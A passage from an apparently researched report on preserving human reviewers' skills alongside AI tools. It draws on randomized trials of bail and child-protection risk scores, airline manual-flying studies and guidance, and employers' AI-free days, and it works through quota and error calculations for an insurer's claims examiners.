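No defendant's bail depended on the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for using the score alone. Throughout that range, following the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. Llama 3, an older language model that received the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the commissioners. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the experiment, and presented these results as an illustration of their method.

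The county calculated the PSA for every case, including those in which the commissioner never saw it. The researchers could therefore tell that commissioners agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it and 76% of the time when they had it. An insurer should likewise run its model on the unaided claims and store the answers where examiners can't see them. It could then check whether examiners' unaided decisions were drifting towards the model's answers.

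### Reports of child abuse and neglect

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a more useful tool. Each weekday morning in the Colorado county, teams of about five social workers discuss the latest reports and decide together which families to investigate, choosing about 30%. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of a foster-care placement within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The score does not use the new allegation, which a team member reads aloud before anyone looks up the score.

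For 17 months from November 2020, the software showed the scores for some families, chosen at random, and withheld them for the others. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. In a trial of a similar tool elsewhere, researchers randomized by team and day, so a family became more likely with each report to have had the tool used on it at least once, which made the groups harder to compare. An insurer faces a smaller version of this problem when two drivers claim for the same collision. An examiner who has seen the model's answer on one claim isn't really judging the other unaided, so both claims should go into the same group.

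Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through hospital records from across the state:

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046) |
| Hospital visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −0.034, or −21% (*p* = 0.068) |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (*p* = 0.004) |
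| Investigated children with an injury found by child protection | 6.0% | +5.1 points (*p* < 0.05) |

The total number of investigations didn't change, so the teams must have chosen better which children to investigate. They weren't simply following the scores, since they were no more likely than before to investigate high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let them focus more on what was new in the report, such as a change in who lived with the child.

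If half of the children were in the group without the tool, withholding it led to about 80 extra hospital visits for injuries. That estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 170 extra visits to slightly fewer visits than with the tool. Grimon and Mills also changed their estimate of the fall in injuries, from 29% when they first published the result to 21% later.

Withholding the tool may also have led to unnecessary investigations. Among families with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, though, so the estimated size of this effect is unreliable.

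A second experiment supports the view that such tools can protect children. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly assigned 4,752 referrals in Northampton County to be reviewed with or without a risk score. When supervisors had the score, they arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted on high scores, so the two tools may have helped in different ways.

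The Colorado data show no sign that the teams came to depend on the tool. If they had become worse at judging families without it, the gap between the two groups should have widened over the 17 months. It stayed about the same for the first three-quarters of the trial and disappeared in the last quarter, probably because there was too little time left for hospital visits to show up. The tool was also temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose scores the teams were supposed to see, and these children did about as well as those in the group without it. But the estimates are imprecise, and looking up a family's history is a modest task to hand over compared with making the whole decision.

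### Why chance should pick the cases

Dane County and the Colorado county could both have let staff decide when to go without the score. Staff would naturally have done so on cases that looked easy, or where little was at stake. Here is what that would do to an insurer's quota, with invented figures for accuracy:

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner with the model | 98% | 88% | 93% |
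| Examiner without the model | 97% | 79% | 88% |

Half of the examiner's claims are easy and half are hard. If the software randomly picks 10% of them for her to judge without the model, the insurer sees 88% accuracy without the model and 93% with it, and correctly concludes that the model helps by five points. If she picks the 10% herself and chooses only easy claims, she gets 97% of them right. She gets 92.4% of the remaining claims right with the model's help, because more of them are hard, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that the model makes her less accurate.

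Suppose she gets out of practice and her unaided accuracy on hard claims falls from 79% to 70%. A random sample would show her overall accuracy dropping from 88% to 83.5%, but the claims she selects herself would still show 97%. They would also give her practice only on claims she can already judge, so she could meet her quota every month while losing the skill it is supposed to protect.

A manager who leaves the model off only for small claims creates the same problems. Her reason is better, because mistakes on small claims cost less, but the insurer learns nothing about how its examiners handle large claims unaided. If some claims are too risky to decide without the model, the insurer should exclude them by a written rule before the draw, so that everyone knows which claims the results don't cover.

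The draw can give some types of claim a higher chance than others. An insurer worried about staged collisions could randomly leave unaided 5% of ordinary claims and 20% of claims in which the two drivers know each other. To estimate accuracy over all claims, the insurer would weight the accuracy for each type by that type's share of the total.

Researchers can evaluate a tool without random assignment, but they have to rule out other explanations for any change. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), which covers a similar child-protection tool in Pennsylvania, relied on trends over time and acknowledged that this is less robust than a randomised trial.

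### How many unaided cases, and how many extra mistakes

Two illustrative calculations show what a quota can measure and what it costs. The first uses the fall in detection that the Polish clinics reported, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The number of unaided cases needed in each period to detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

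The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). With these rates, *n* is about 820.

Suppose each reviewer handles 20 cases a day, 10% of them unaided. Ten reviewers together complete 20 unaided cases a day and reach the 820 needed for each of the two periods in 41 working days. One reviewer needs 410 working days, or almost two years, per period. An employer can therefore track a team this way, but an individual reviewer might change jobs before the employer has enough evidence about her. The team's average can also hide a steep decline in one member.

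Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the rate fell by only three points, to 25.4%, the team would need about 3,400 unaided cases in each period, or 170 working days. Halving the quota to 5% would double these times.

The second calculation estimates the extra errors for an employer that decides 10,000 cases a month and leaves 10% unaided. If reviewers get 12% of cases wrong without the AI and 8% with it, the 1,000 unaided cases will contain 120 errors instead of 80. The quota therefore adds about 40 errors a month to the 800 expected if reviewers had the AI for every case.

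How many errors this adds depends on how much the AI helps. In Dane County, where the score made no measurable difference, even withholding it in 50% of cases seems to have done defendants no harm. If a better AI cut the aided error rate from 8% to 4%, the same 10% quota would add 80 errors a month instead of 40, though reviewers would be no less accurate on their own.

A smaller quota delays a given measurement but doesn't reduce the number of extra errors it causes. At four extra errors per 100 unaided cases, collecting 820 of them leads to about 33 extra errors, whether it takes one month or one year. An employer that only wants to measure unaided performance could therefore choose a small quota and wait, or run a larger one for a few weeks every year.

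### Revealing the AI's answer before the decision takes effect

The employer can avoid much of this downside if the decision can wait. In the unaided cases, the reviewer can lock in her answer before seeing the AI's, and somebody can review any disagreement before the customer hears anything. The employer then uses the locked answer to measure her unaided performance and the reviewed answer to decide the customer's case.

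To see how much this might save, take the same 1,000 unaided cases and suppose that the AI disagrees with the reviewer on 150. She is wrong in 100 of those and right in 50. In another 20 cases, both are wrong in the same way, and the check misses them. How well people settle disagreements is borrowed here from the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues recombined:

| What happens when the AI disagrees | Errors per 1,000 cases |
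|---|---|
| Her unaided answer stands | 120 |
| She reconsiders it herself | 96 |
| A colleague decides without seeing either answer | 76 |
| For comparison: ordinary work with the AI | 80 |

Letting the reviewer reconsider removes more than half of the extra errors. Sending the disagreements to a colleague removes all of them but adds 150 second reviews a month. The rates come from other tasks, so an insurer would have to measure its own.

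Delaying the AI's answer until the reviewer has made a judgment suits a motor claim, which can usually wait an hour, but not a colonoscopy, where the patient would need a second examination. A bail hearing is somewhere in between. The commissioner could write down a provisional decision, open an envelope containing the PSA and then rule, which would take a minute or two. The Colorado teams already heard the allegation before looking up the score, but they recorded no decision at that point, so nobody can tell what they would have done without the score. Neither county tested a delayed reveal.

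Like anyone who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer, the reviewer may put in less effort because she knows help is coming. The insurer could reveal the AI's answer only on larger claims, let her decisions on small ones stand, and compare how carefully she works on each.

The safeguard also limits what the employer can learn about the AI. Grimon and Mills could not have shown that the tool protected children unless the decisions made without it took effect. If the teams had corrected those decisions afterwards, hospital visits in the two groups would have been similar, hiding the benefit. An employer therefore needs to let some unaided decisions stand until it knows whether its AI improves real outcomes, after which it has much less reason to do so.

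### Whether it is right to withhold a tool that helps

The ethical objection is that setting an unaided quota means knowingly giving some people worse decisions to benefit others. The people who get the worse decisions usually haven't agreed to this. In Colorado, families whom the teams decide not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, and a child at risk can't consent. If the injury estimate is right, a permanent 10% quota applied to the same 4,681 children would lead to about 16 extra hospital visits.

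Researchers can reply that before an experiment, nobody knows whether the tool helps. Dane County, for example, decided to print the score for all eligible defendants from January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final report came out four years later and found no benefit, so the defendants who went without the score had apparently lost nothing. But this reply no longer works once an experiment has shown that the tool helps. The Colorado county made its tool available for all children when the trial ended, whereas a permanent quota would keep withholding it in some cases.

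Another reply is that keeping reviewers skilled protects people who will depend on them in the future when the AI fails. But it is hard to justify extra injuries to children on those grounds without evidence that a quota of AI-free cases preserves skill.

Measuring whether the tool still helps is a better reason to withhold it than keeping reviewers in practice. A tool that helped in 2022 may stop helping when the population changes or when staff start to follow it carelessly, and an agency that uses it on every case has no current comparison that would show this. People whose cases are decided without the tool bear a small risk so that the agency can check the tool it uses on everyone, including them in any later case. This justifies withholding it only in as many cases as the measurement requires, which may be far fewer than a reviewer would need for practice.

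Random selection at least spreads the risk fairly, since a manager can't concentrate it on customers who are unlikely to complain. However, the Colorado design kept each family in the same group, so a child reported five times could go without the tool all five times. That was sensible in a limited trial, but in a permanent quota, a new draw for each report would be fairer, even though it would make long-term outcomes harder to compare.

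An employer can avoid the problem by having reviewers practise on closed cases, where a mistake harms nobody. Duolingo did something similar when it slipped sessions from past exams into its proctors' ordinary work. Reviewers who know that a case is closed may not try as hard, and the employer knows the right answer only for cases where the truth came out. But in child protection, where an unaided mistake can put a child in hospital, it seems much better to start with closed cases, and with showing reviewers the algorithm's output after they have made their own judgment, than to let unaided decisions stand.

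## Airline pilots and short returns to manual control

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation, but they have to take over if it fails, so they need practice at flying by hand. Airlines can't pick flights at random and switch off the autopilot regardless of the weather. Regulators in the US and Europe instead encourage them to let pilots fly manually on ordinary passenger flights, at moments when a mistake would do little harm. Few professions have done manual work alongside reliable automation for as long as pilots have, but the regulators have never set how much manual flying pilots should do.

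### Ten minutes of manual work

Bainbridge proposed short spells of manual control to keep operators skilled. An experiment 13 years later suggested that people also supervise a machine better after briefly doing its job.

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people work in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel manually. The engine task was automated, and participants had to notice when the automation failed. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to automation. In another, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. Control groups left the task automated for the full 90 minutes.

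All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a manual block caught significantly more after it. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it didn't test whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

It isn't clear why the block helped. Handling the engine readings may have reminded people what normal ones looked like, or the change of activity may have made them more alert. The control groups kept the same mix of tasks throughout, so comparing against them can't separate the two explanations. The result also concerns how well people watched the automation, so it is little evidence of whether they would be any better at the engine task a month later.

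If something similar happened in case review, an unaided quota would cause fewer extra mistakes overall than it seems to. The claims examiner made about 18 extra mistakes a year on the 440 claims she decided without the model. If deciding those claims also made her more alert to the model's errors on the other 8,360, an accuracy gain of about a fifth of a percentage point on those would offset all 18. None of the clinical or court studies tested for such an effect.

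The effect may not be as large for a claims examiner. The manual block took up 11% of the session, about twice the share of a 5% quota, and it was continuous, while a quota scatters single claims through the day. Hilburn also points out in *Dynamic Decision Aiding* that the early evidence for handing tasks back to people generally came from control and monitoring work. Watching readings that hardly ever go wrong is more tedious than opening a new claim every 12 minutes, so the examiner may have less attention to recover.

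Giving manual work only to the people who were missing failures also helped, and it would be cheaper for an employer. But the insurer would first have to find out which examiners miss the model's mistakes, which it could do by planting some wrong recommendations, as Duolingo did with its proctors.

### What 16 airline pilots could still do by hand

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. A copilot did routine jobs when the pilots asked, but had instructions not to point out problems.

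The researchers first tested hand-flying. In one condition, pilots could follow the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. In another, they had only the basic instruments, which is known as flying on raw data. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in five of 48 in each manual condition. Those differences could be due to chance. On the approach, the few pilots who drifted off the landing path noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

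The pilots did worse in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director on and the autothrottle still controlling engine power, but only two of 32 on raw data. Casner and colleagues had seen similar errors during the arrival and suspected that the cause was either the autothrottle or pilots' understanding of how it works with the autopilot off.

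The researchers judged these hand-eye skills to be rusty but largely intact, although the pilots practised them little. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said they at least sometimes flew with everything off.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. A modern airliner's flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg automatically. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by ground radio beacons. They had all learned to do this in training but had not kept practicing it.

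| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune in the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

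Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. The pilots' main trouble was keeping track of where they were and what came next, as nearly all could still work the beacon equipment. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

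The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Faulty instrument | Pilot remarked on a problem | Pilot checked other instruments | Pilot diagnosed the fault | Aircraft went off altitude, off heading or close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

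The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, the pilots had no correct reading to check. When the first stall warning came, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, and the others got between four and 13.

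A pilot who says the altimeter looks odd but still follows it is much like a claims examiner who doubts a recommendation to pay but still clicks "pay".

The amount of practice the pilots reported was a poor predictor of their performance. For example, the seven who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Perhaps they had practised only a few familiar failures.

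Attention was a better predictor of performance. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots have lost the skill of navigating because they stopped following along while the computer does it.

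That is plausible, but the researchers measured daydreaming and errors on the same day. A tired pilot might daydream more and make more errors without having lost any skill. With only 16 pilots, one or two can also strongly influence a correlation.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots either, so they inferred the decline from thorough past training and poor results in the simulator. An older experiment, reported by Mengelkoch and two colleagues in 1971, supports them. Pilots who had been trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months retained their hand-eye skills well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly without passengers by looking out of the window, but loses the right to fly on instruments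 after six months.

### Practice keeps only what it exercises

A pilot who turns off the autopilot and follows the flight director practises moving the controls, but the computer still works out where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues think this common form of practice probably isn't enough even to keep pilots sharp at reading the instruments. It also gives them no practice at navigating.

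A quota of unaided cases could fail in the same way. An insurer might hide the model's "pay" or "refer" recommendation but leave its summary of the driver's statement and its highlights on the photographs. The examiner would then practise weighing the evidence but not finding it. If an outage removed the summary and highlights too, she would have to find the evidence herself and would be out of practice. On unaided cases, the employer should therefore switch off every kind of AI output that it expects staff to manage without.

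Casner and colleagues also consider having pilots follow the computer's work more actively, which could preserve their thinking skills with the automation left on. Crews are already supposed to do this. For instance, when the computer calculates a new point at which to start the descent, they should make a rough calculation of their own. But the researchers question whether people can monitor much better than they do now, since there is growing evidence that they struggle to stay focused on a system that seldom fails. That should worry any employer that relies on telling reviewers to check AI recommendations carefully.

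### Encouragement, but no fixed amount

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. The FAA reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover from a dangerous situation. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload is low and the aircraft is outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. It also noted that pilots on flights with extra crew may get less practice than others.

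The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave similar advice three months later. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) observed that some European airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

The FAA went further in November 2022 with *Flightpath Management*, guidance without the force of law that encourages pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand from time to time, and potentially the entire flight. The agency also wants pilots to practise with various combinations of automation, including none. It recognises that manual flying involves thinking as well as handling. It reports that in accidents and incidents where something unusual had happened, pilots' manual errors were related to weak cognitive skills, which fits what Casner and colleagues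 saw in the simulator.

The most recent change came on 23 June 2025, when EASA revised its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). The agency refers airlines to the American guidance but is more cautious about extensive manual flying on passenger flights, and asks them to assess the conditions carefully first. It no longer asks them to agree those conditions with their national authority. Its recommendations remain voluntary, and it concluded that the safety concern didn't justify a binding directive. The bulletin describes airlines' policies in almost the same words as in 2013, so either the policies still differ as much as they did then or EASA hasn't surveyed them again.

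None of these documents sets a minimum amount of manual flying. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA advises airlines to avoid quotas "unless based on validated scientific evidence", and gives ten hours a month as an example. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so ten hours a month would have been nearly a fifth of their flying time.

The FAA doesn't explain its objection, but a fixed quota of manual flying hours could be dangerous. A pilot who is three hours short at the end of the month has a reason to switch off the autopilot in bad weather or crowded airspace. An insurer avoids this problem if its software selects the claims that reviewers judge without AI, but it has no better evidence than an airline on how large the quota should be.

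### How crews choose the moment

The FAA wants the captain to decide on each flight whether manual flying is appropriate, rather than meet a quota. The captain should consider the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, condition of the aircraft, and the crew's fatigue and experience. The FAA warns airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so by day in clear weather. EASA lists similar factors. Both agencies also want pilots to know when to leave the automation on, for example when the workload is high or when a procedure requires the autopilot's precision.

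Unlike reviewers whose unaided cases are drawn at random, pilots get most of their manual practice when flying is easiest. This is reasonable, because a mistake in flight can kill everyone on board, but it doesn't prepare them for an automation failure in a storm. Airlines leave dangerous situations to the simulator, where US rules require pilots to practise manoeuvres such as recovering from a stall.

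Leaving the choice to captains also makes it easy for them to practise very little. A captain who is tired, running late or unsure of a new copilot has a legitimate reason to leave the autopilot on, and most flights probably offer such a reason. Only two of the 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues surveyed ever practised with everything off. The pilots answered in 2013 at the latest, so the survey can't show whether the FAA's encouragement has changed anything since.

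### What the auditors found

In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of how well the FAA was dealing with pilots' growing use of automation. The auditors wrote that the FAA was "not well positioned to determine how often air carrier pilots manually fly aircraft", as quoted in Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). They also found that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing pilots' manual skills or their ability to monitor automation.

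According to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*, the FAA hadn't checked whether airlines were following its 2013 recommendation or whether pilots were spending more time flying by hand, so three years later it could not say whether the recommendation had had any effect.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also cites an FAA estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time. The remaining 10% is twice a 5% quota, but the FAA noted in 2022 that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, so they repeatedly practise the same two parts of the flight.

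Asking pilots how much they practise is a poor substitute for measuring their skill. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying* quotes the auditors on a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that tested 30 experienced US airline pilots. Four in five said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's overall scores for manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standards. The auditors took this as a sign that pilots overestimate their skills. The result is less encouraging than that of the hand-flying test by Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation.

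The FAA told the auditors that it shared their concern about over-reliance on automation, and agreed to help airlines evaluate how well pilots monitor it. But the FAA disagreed that pilots' training was insufficient.

EASA suggests a more practical way to track the effects of manual flying. Airlines can use recorded flight data to monitor how often and how far pilots deviate from the usual precision, then adjust their policies accordingly. This could show whether manual flying causes problems on passenger flights. It is a weaker test of skill, because pilots who choose calm moments to fly manually will look good in the data even if they would struggle in worse conditions. EASA doesn't ask airlines to count each pilot's manual hours. The equivalent count would cost an insurer almost nothing, because its software already records which claims the examiner decided without the model.

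### How far pilots resemble case reviewers

Pilots and case reviewers both supervise a system that is usually right, get less practice as it takes over more of the work, and have to work without it when it fails. The hard part is often realising that the system's output is wrong and responding to the error.

The comparison is less reassuring about which skills last. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up best, but claims examiners hardly use such skills. Their work depends on the kind of thinking that seemed to fade. Endoscopists need skilled hands, but they steer the instrument themselves whether or not the AI is on, so they practice that skill daily. The software takes over part of the search for polyps, which is closer to what the flight management computer does for pilots.

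Pilots also get better feedback than the claims examiner does. If the aircraft drifts off its altitude, the instruments show it within seconds and the pilot can correct it. The examiner seldom finds out about her mistakes, so she probably learns less from an hour of reviewing claims without AI than a pilot learns from an hour of manual flying.

Aviation has another safeguard that an insurer may lack, which is regular testing. Airline pilots must demonstrate manual manoeuvres in training and checks throughout their careers. An airline can let its captains decide how much to practise partly because a pilot who has become dangerously rusty should fail one of those checks. If an insurer gave its examiners the same discretion without the checks, an examiner could avoid assessing claims without AI for years, and nobody would discover how much skill she had lost.

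On the other hand, a pilot has to fly the aircraft as soon as the autopilot disconnects, while the examiner can put a difficult claim aside until the next morning and ask a colleague about it.

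## No-AI days, staff rotation and professional guidance

The FAA lets airline captains decide when to fly by hand. Some office employers now instead schedule days or sessions when staff switch off their AI tools. These employers have published almost nothing about how this affects staff skills, and what consultants and medical specialists have written is mostly recommendations.

### A day without AI for programmers

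No AI Fridays is a website that asks software companies to turn off their AI coding assistants one day a week, so that developers write code and read documentation themselves. Its founder believes that people who use AI constantly stop noticing the choices it makes for them, and that a day without it gives them a chance to look back at those choices. The site links to the Anthropic trial in which developers did worse on a quiz after using an assistant, but that trial didn't test a weekly break.

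In late August 2026, the site listed one participant, htmx, a free software library for building web pages. The entry is signed by "the CEO of HTMX", but according to htmx's page of project lore, the project once declared everyone its CEO to fend off a "hostile takeover attempt". The pledge is therefore better evidence that some programmers like the idea than that a company has adopted it. The site reports no results.

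Participants may still use AI tools that review code, because people can learn from feedback on code they wrote by hand. This suits developers who want to practise writing code. But where AI writes most of the code and engineers approve it, the engineers also need to be able to find mistakes, and using an AI reviewer on Fridays gives them less practice at that.

No Sloptober (2026), a challenge to go without AI tools for all of October, rules out AI code review, but it is addressed to individuals. So far, most AI-free schedules in software seem to be personal habits. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025) describes one he started as a senior engineer because he worried about losing skills he already had.

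### What companies told a consultancy

Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), who work at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), report on the firm's survey of 70 senior executives in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*. Half of the executives said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

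These figures come from BCG, a consultancy that sells advice to companies with this kind of problem. They are also based on executives' impressions, and nobody tested the executives' staff without AI.

The article describes a few rules that companies have adopted. An unnamed Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month for all its business and support functions. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event at which teams spend three days building prototypes without AI.

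The bank's staff spend their session on case studies, design exercises, team retrospectives and briefings rather than their ordinary work. A loan officer may reason better afterwards, but she hasn't practised assessing loan applications. The airline pilots who practised hand-flying kept that skill but got worse at navigating, so there is little reason to expect a general thinking session to preserve a specific skill.

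Some proposed measures are even further removed from the work itself. Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles to protect its staff from "cognitive atrophy", according to Yana Lubnina's *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Shell's rule for junior staff is more relevant. They must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis on their own before they use AI to refine it. The rule applies independent-first judgment to real work, and to the people who probably have the most to gain from it. Goel and colleagues report early results that include better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but they give no figures and don't compare these juniors with others who used AI from the start.

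David Martin, one of the three BCG consultants, has also suggested taking a week off AI every quarter. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* presents this as advice to individuals, who would use the week to prove that they can still do the job as well without AI. The BCG article doesn't recommend it to companies.

A week without AI is only as good a test of skill as the feedback people get on their work. A developer whose skills had faded would soon notice, because her code wouldn't run. A claims examiner could finish the week feeling competent, because she seldom learns which claims she got wrong. She would need a colleague to check a sample of her decisions.

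### Employers that reward people for using AI

Many employers are instead pushing staff to use AI more. According to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026), Microsoft required its developers to use AI and made that use a core measure in their appraisals, and Accenture tied senior employees' promotion prospects to AI use. The law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a shared bonus of £1 million if they logged a million prompts in a year.

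At a company like that, an employee who voluntarily stops using AI on Fridays could hurt her own appraisal or her colleagues' bonus. An employer that wants some work done without AI would at least have to exclude that time from its usage figures.

Counting AI-free cases could also backfire. When Amazon ranked staff by AI use on internal leaderboards, some automated unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and the company took the leaderboards offline. If an insurer required examiners to review 40 claims a month without AI and let them choose the claims, some would presumably pick the 40 quickest.

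### What doctors and sonographers recommend

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) offers guidance for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. Trainees would have to learn to scan and measure without AI, and get AI tools only after demonstrating the core skills. Qualified sonographers would have periodic unaided practice, competency assessments and "AI-off" scenarios in their continuing training. The guidance gives no frequency for these.

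Elnaeem's recommendations come from a single-author review and are not a professional society's rules. Elnaeem found no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers and notes that no practising sonographers have validated the recommendations. The review also cites a 2026 editorial from the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology calling for training that preserves unaided competence, but existing ultrasound standards have only begun to address AI.

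Elnaeem's account of a mammography experiment suggests that reviewers need their own skill even when they use AI. When the software gave correct advice, readers were right about 80% of the time. When the advice was deliberately wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced.

Working without AI may not teach people to resist wrong recommendations, because they don't see any. Elnaeem therefore also suggests simulations in which the AI gives incorrect advice. Some of the companies in the BCG article run similar "failure drills". An employer worried about both outages and overreliance would probably need both no-AI practice and these simulations.

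AI-free practice also depends on people already knowing how to work without AI. In another study that Elnaeem describes, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used AI guidance to scan the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough for a basic assessment of the heart's main pumping chamber. A hospital that relied on such nurses would have to cancel their scans on an AI-free day or bring in a sonographer.

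*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) surveyed lung specialists who perform procedures such as guiding a camera into the airways on their views of countermeasures to deskilling. Of the 150 doctors invited, 118 replied, from ten countries.

| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Routine AI use could erode procedural skills | 73% |
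| AI could keep trainees from developing independent skills | 83% |
| Training needs sessions without AI | 84% |
| Simulation is important for maintaining competence | 86% |
| Hospitals should monitor performance over time after introducing AI | 78% |
| Institutions need governance rules, including a minimum number of procedures without AI | 70% |

The survey had no separate question about periodic AI-free procedures on patients. The last statement comes closest, but it combines a minimum number with governance rules in general, so some of the 70% may have wanted the rules without the minimum. The AI-free training sessions could take place on a simulator, with no risk to patients.

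The doctors were mostly predicting, since AI is still uncommon in their field. Marchi and Corbetta recruited them through professional networks, and more than half worked at academic hospitals, where people may hear more about deskilling. The statements didn't mention any drawbacks, such as longer procedures or missed tumours.

Respondents may also have agreed rather easily. Only 45 of the 118 said they were already familiar with automation bias, but 96 called it clinically relevant after the questionnaire defined it, so at least 51 of those 96 had not reported knowing the idea beforehand.

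Marchi and Corbetta support a minimum number of procedures by writing that the FAA mandates minimum manual flying hours, but the FAA's guidance to airlines sets no such minimum. They use aviation only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that their specialty has no agreed minimum volumes for its procedures. A hospital that wanted a minimum for AI-free procedures would have to choose the number itself.

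### Has anyone measured a rotation?

Neither Goel and colleagues nor Marchi and Corbetta give an example of a workplace that rotates reviewers through manual work and has measured the result, whether in content moderation, insurance claims, tax, radiology or security screening.

The closest evidence on AI-free days comes from the colonoscopy clinics. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 47% of the analysed examinations on AI-free days. That is more than twice the share that one AI-free day a week would provide, yet their unaided detection fell, while in Japan it held steady. The clinics differed in too many other ways to show whether the schedule mattered, and none had chosen its schedule to preserve skill.

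An employer could improve on this without much difficulty. An insurer introducing AI-free weeks could start a randomly chosen half of its examiners six months before the rest, and test both groups on the same closed claims just before the second group began.

### A fixed day, a rotation or a random quota

Until someone runs such a comparison, an employer has to choose by working out what each schedule would do to its own staff and caseload. Suppose the insurer has 20 examiners. Each decides 40 claims a day with the model, at 12 minutes a claim. An unaided claim takes 16 minutes, so an examiner would finish 30 on a day without AI. The figures below assume 44 working weeks a year.

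| | AI-free Friday | One AI-free week a quarter, in turns | Random 5% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided claims per examiner a year | 1,320 | 600 | 440 |
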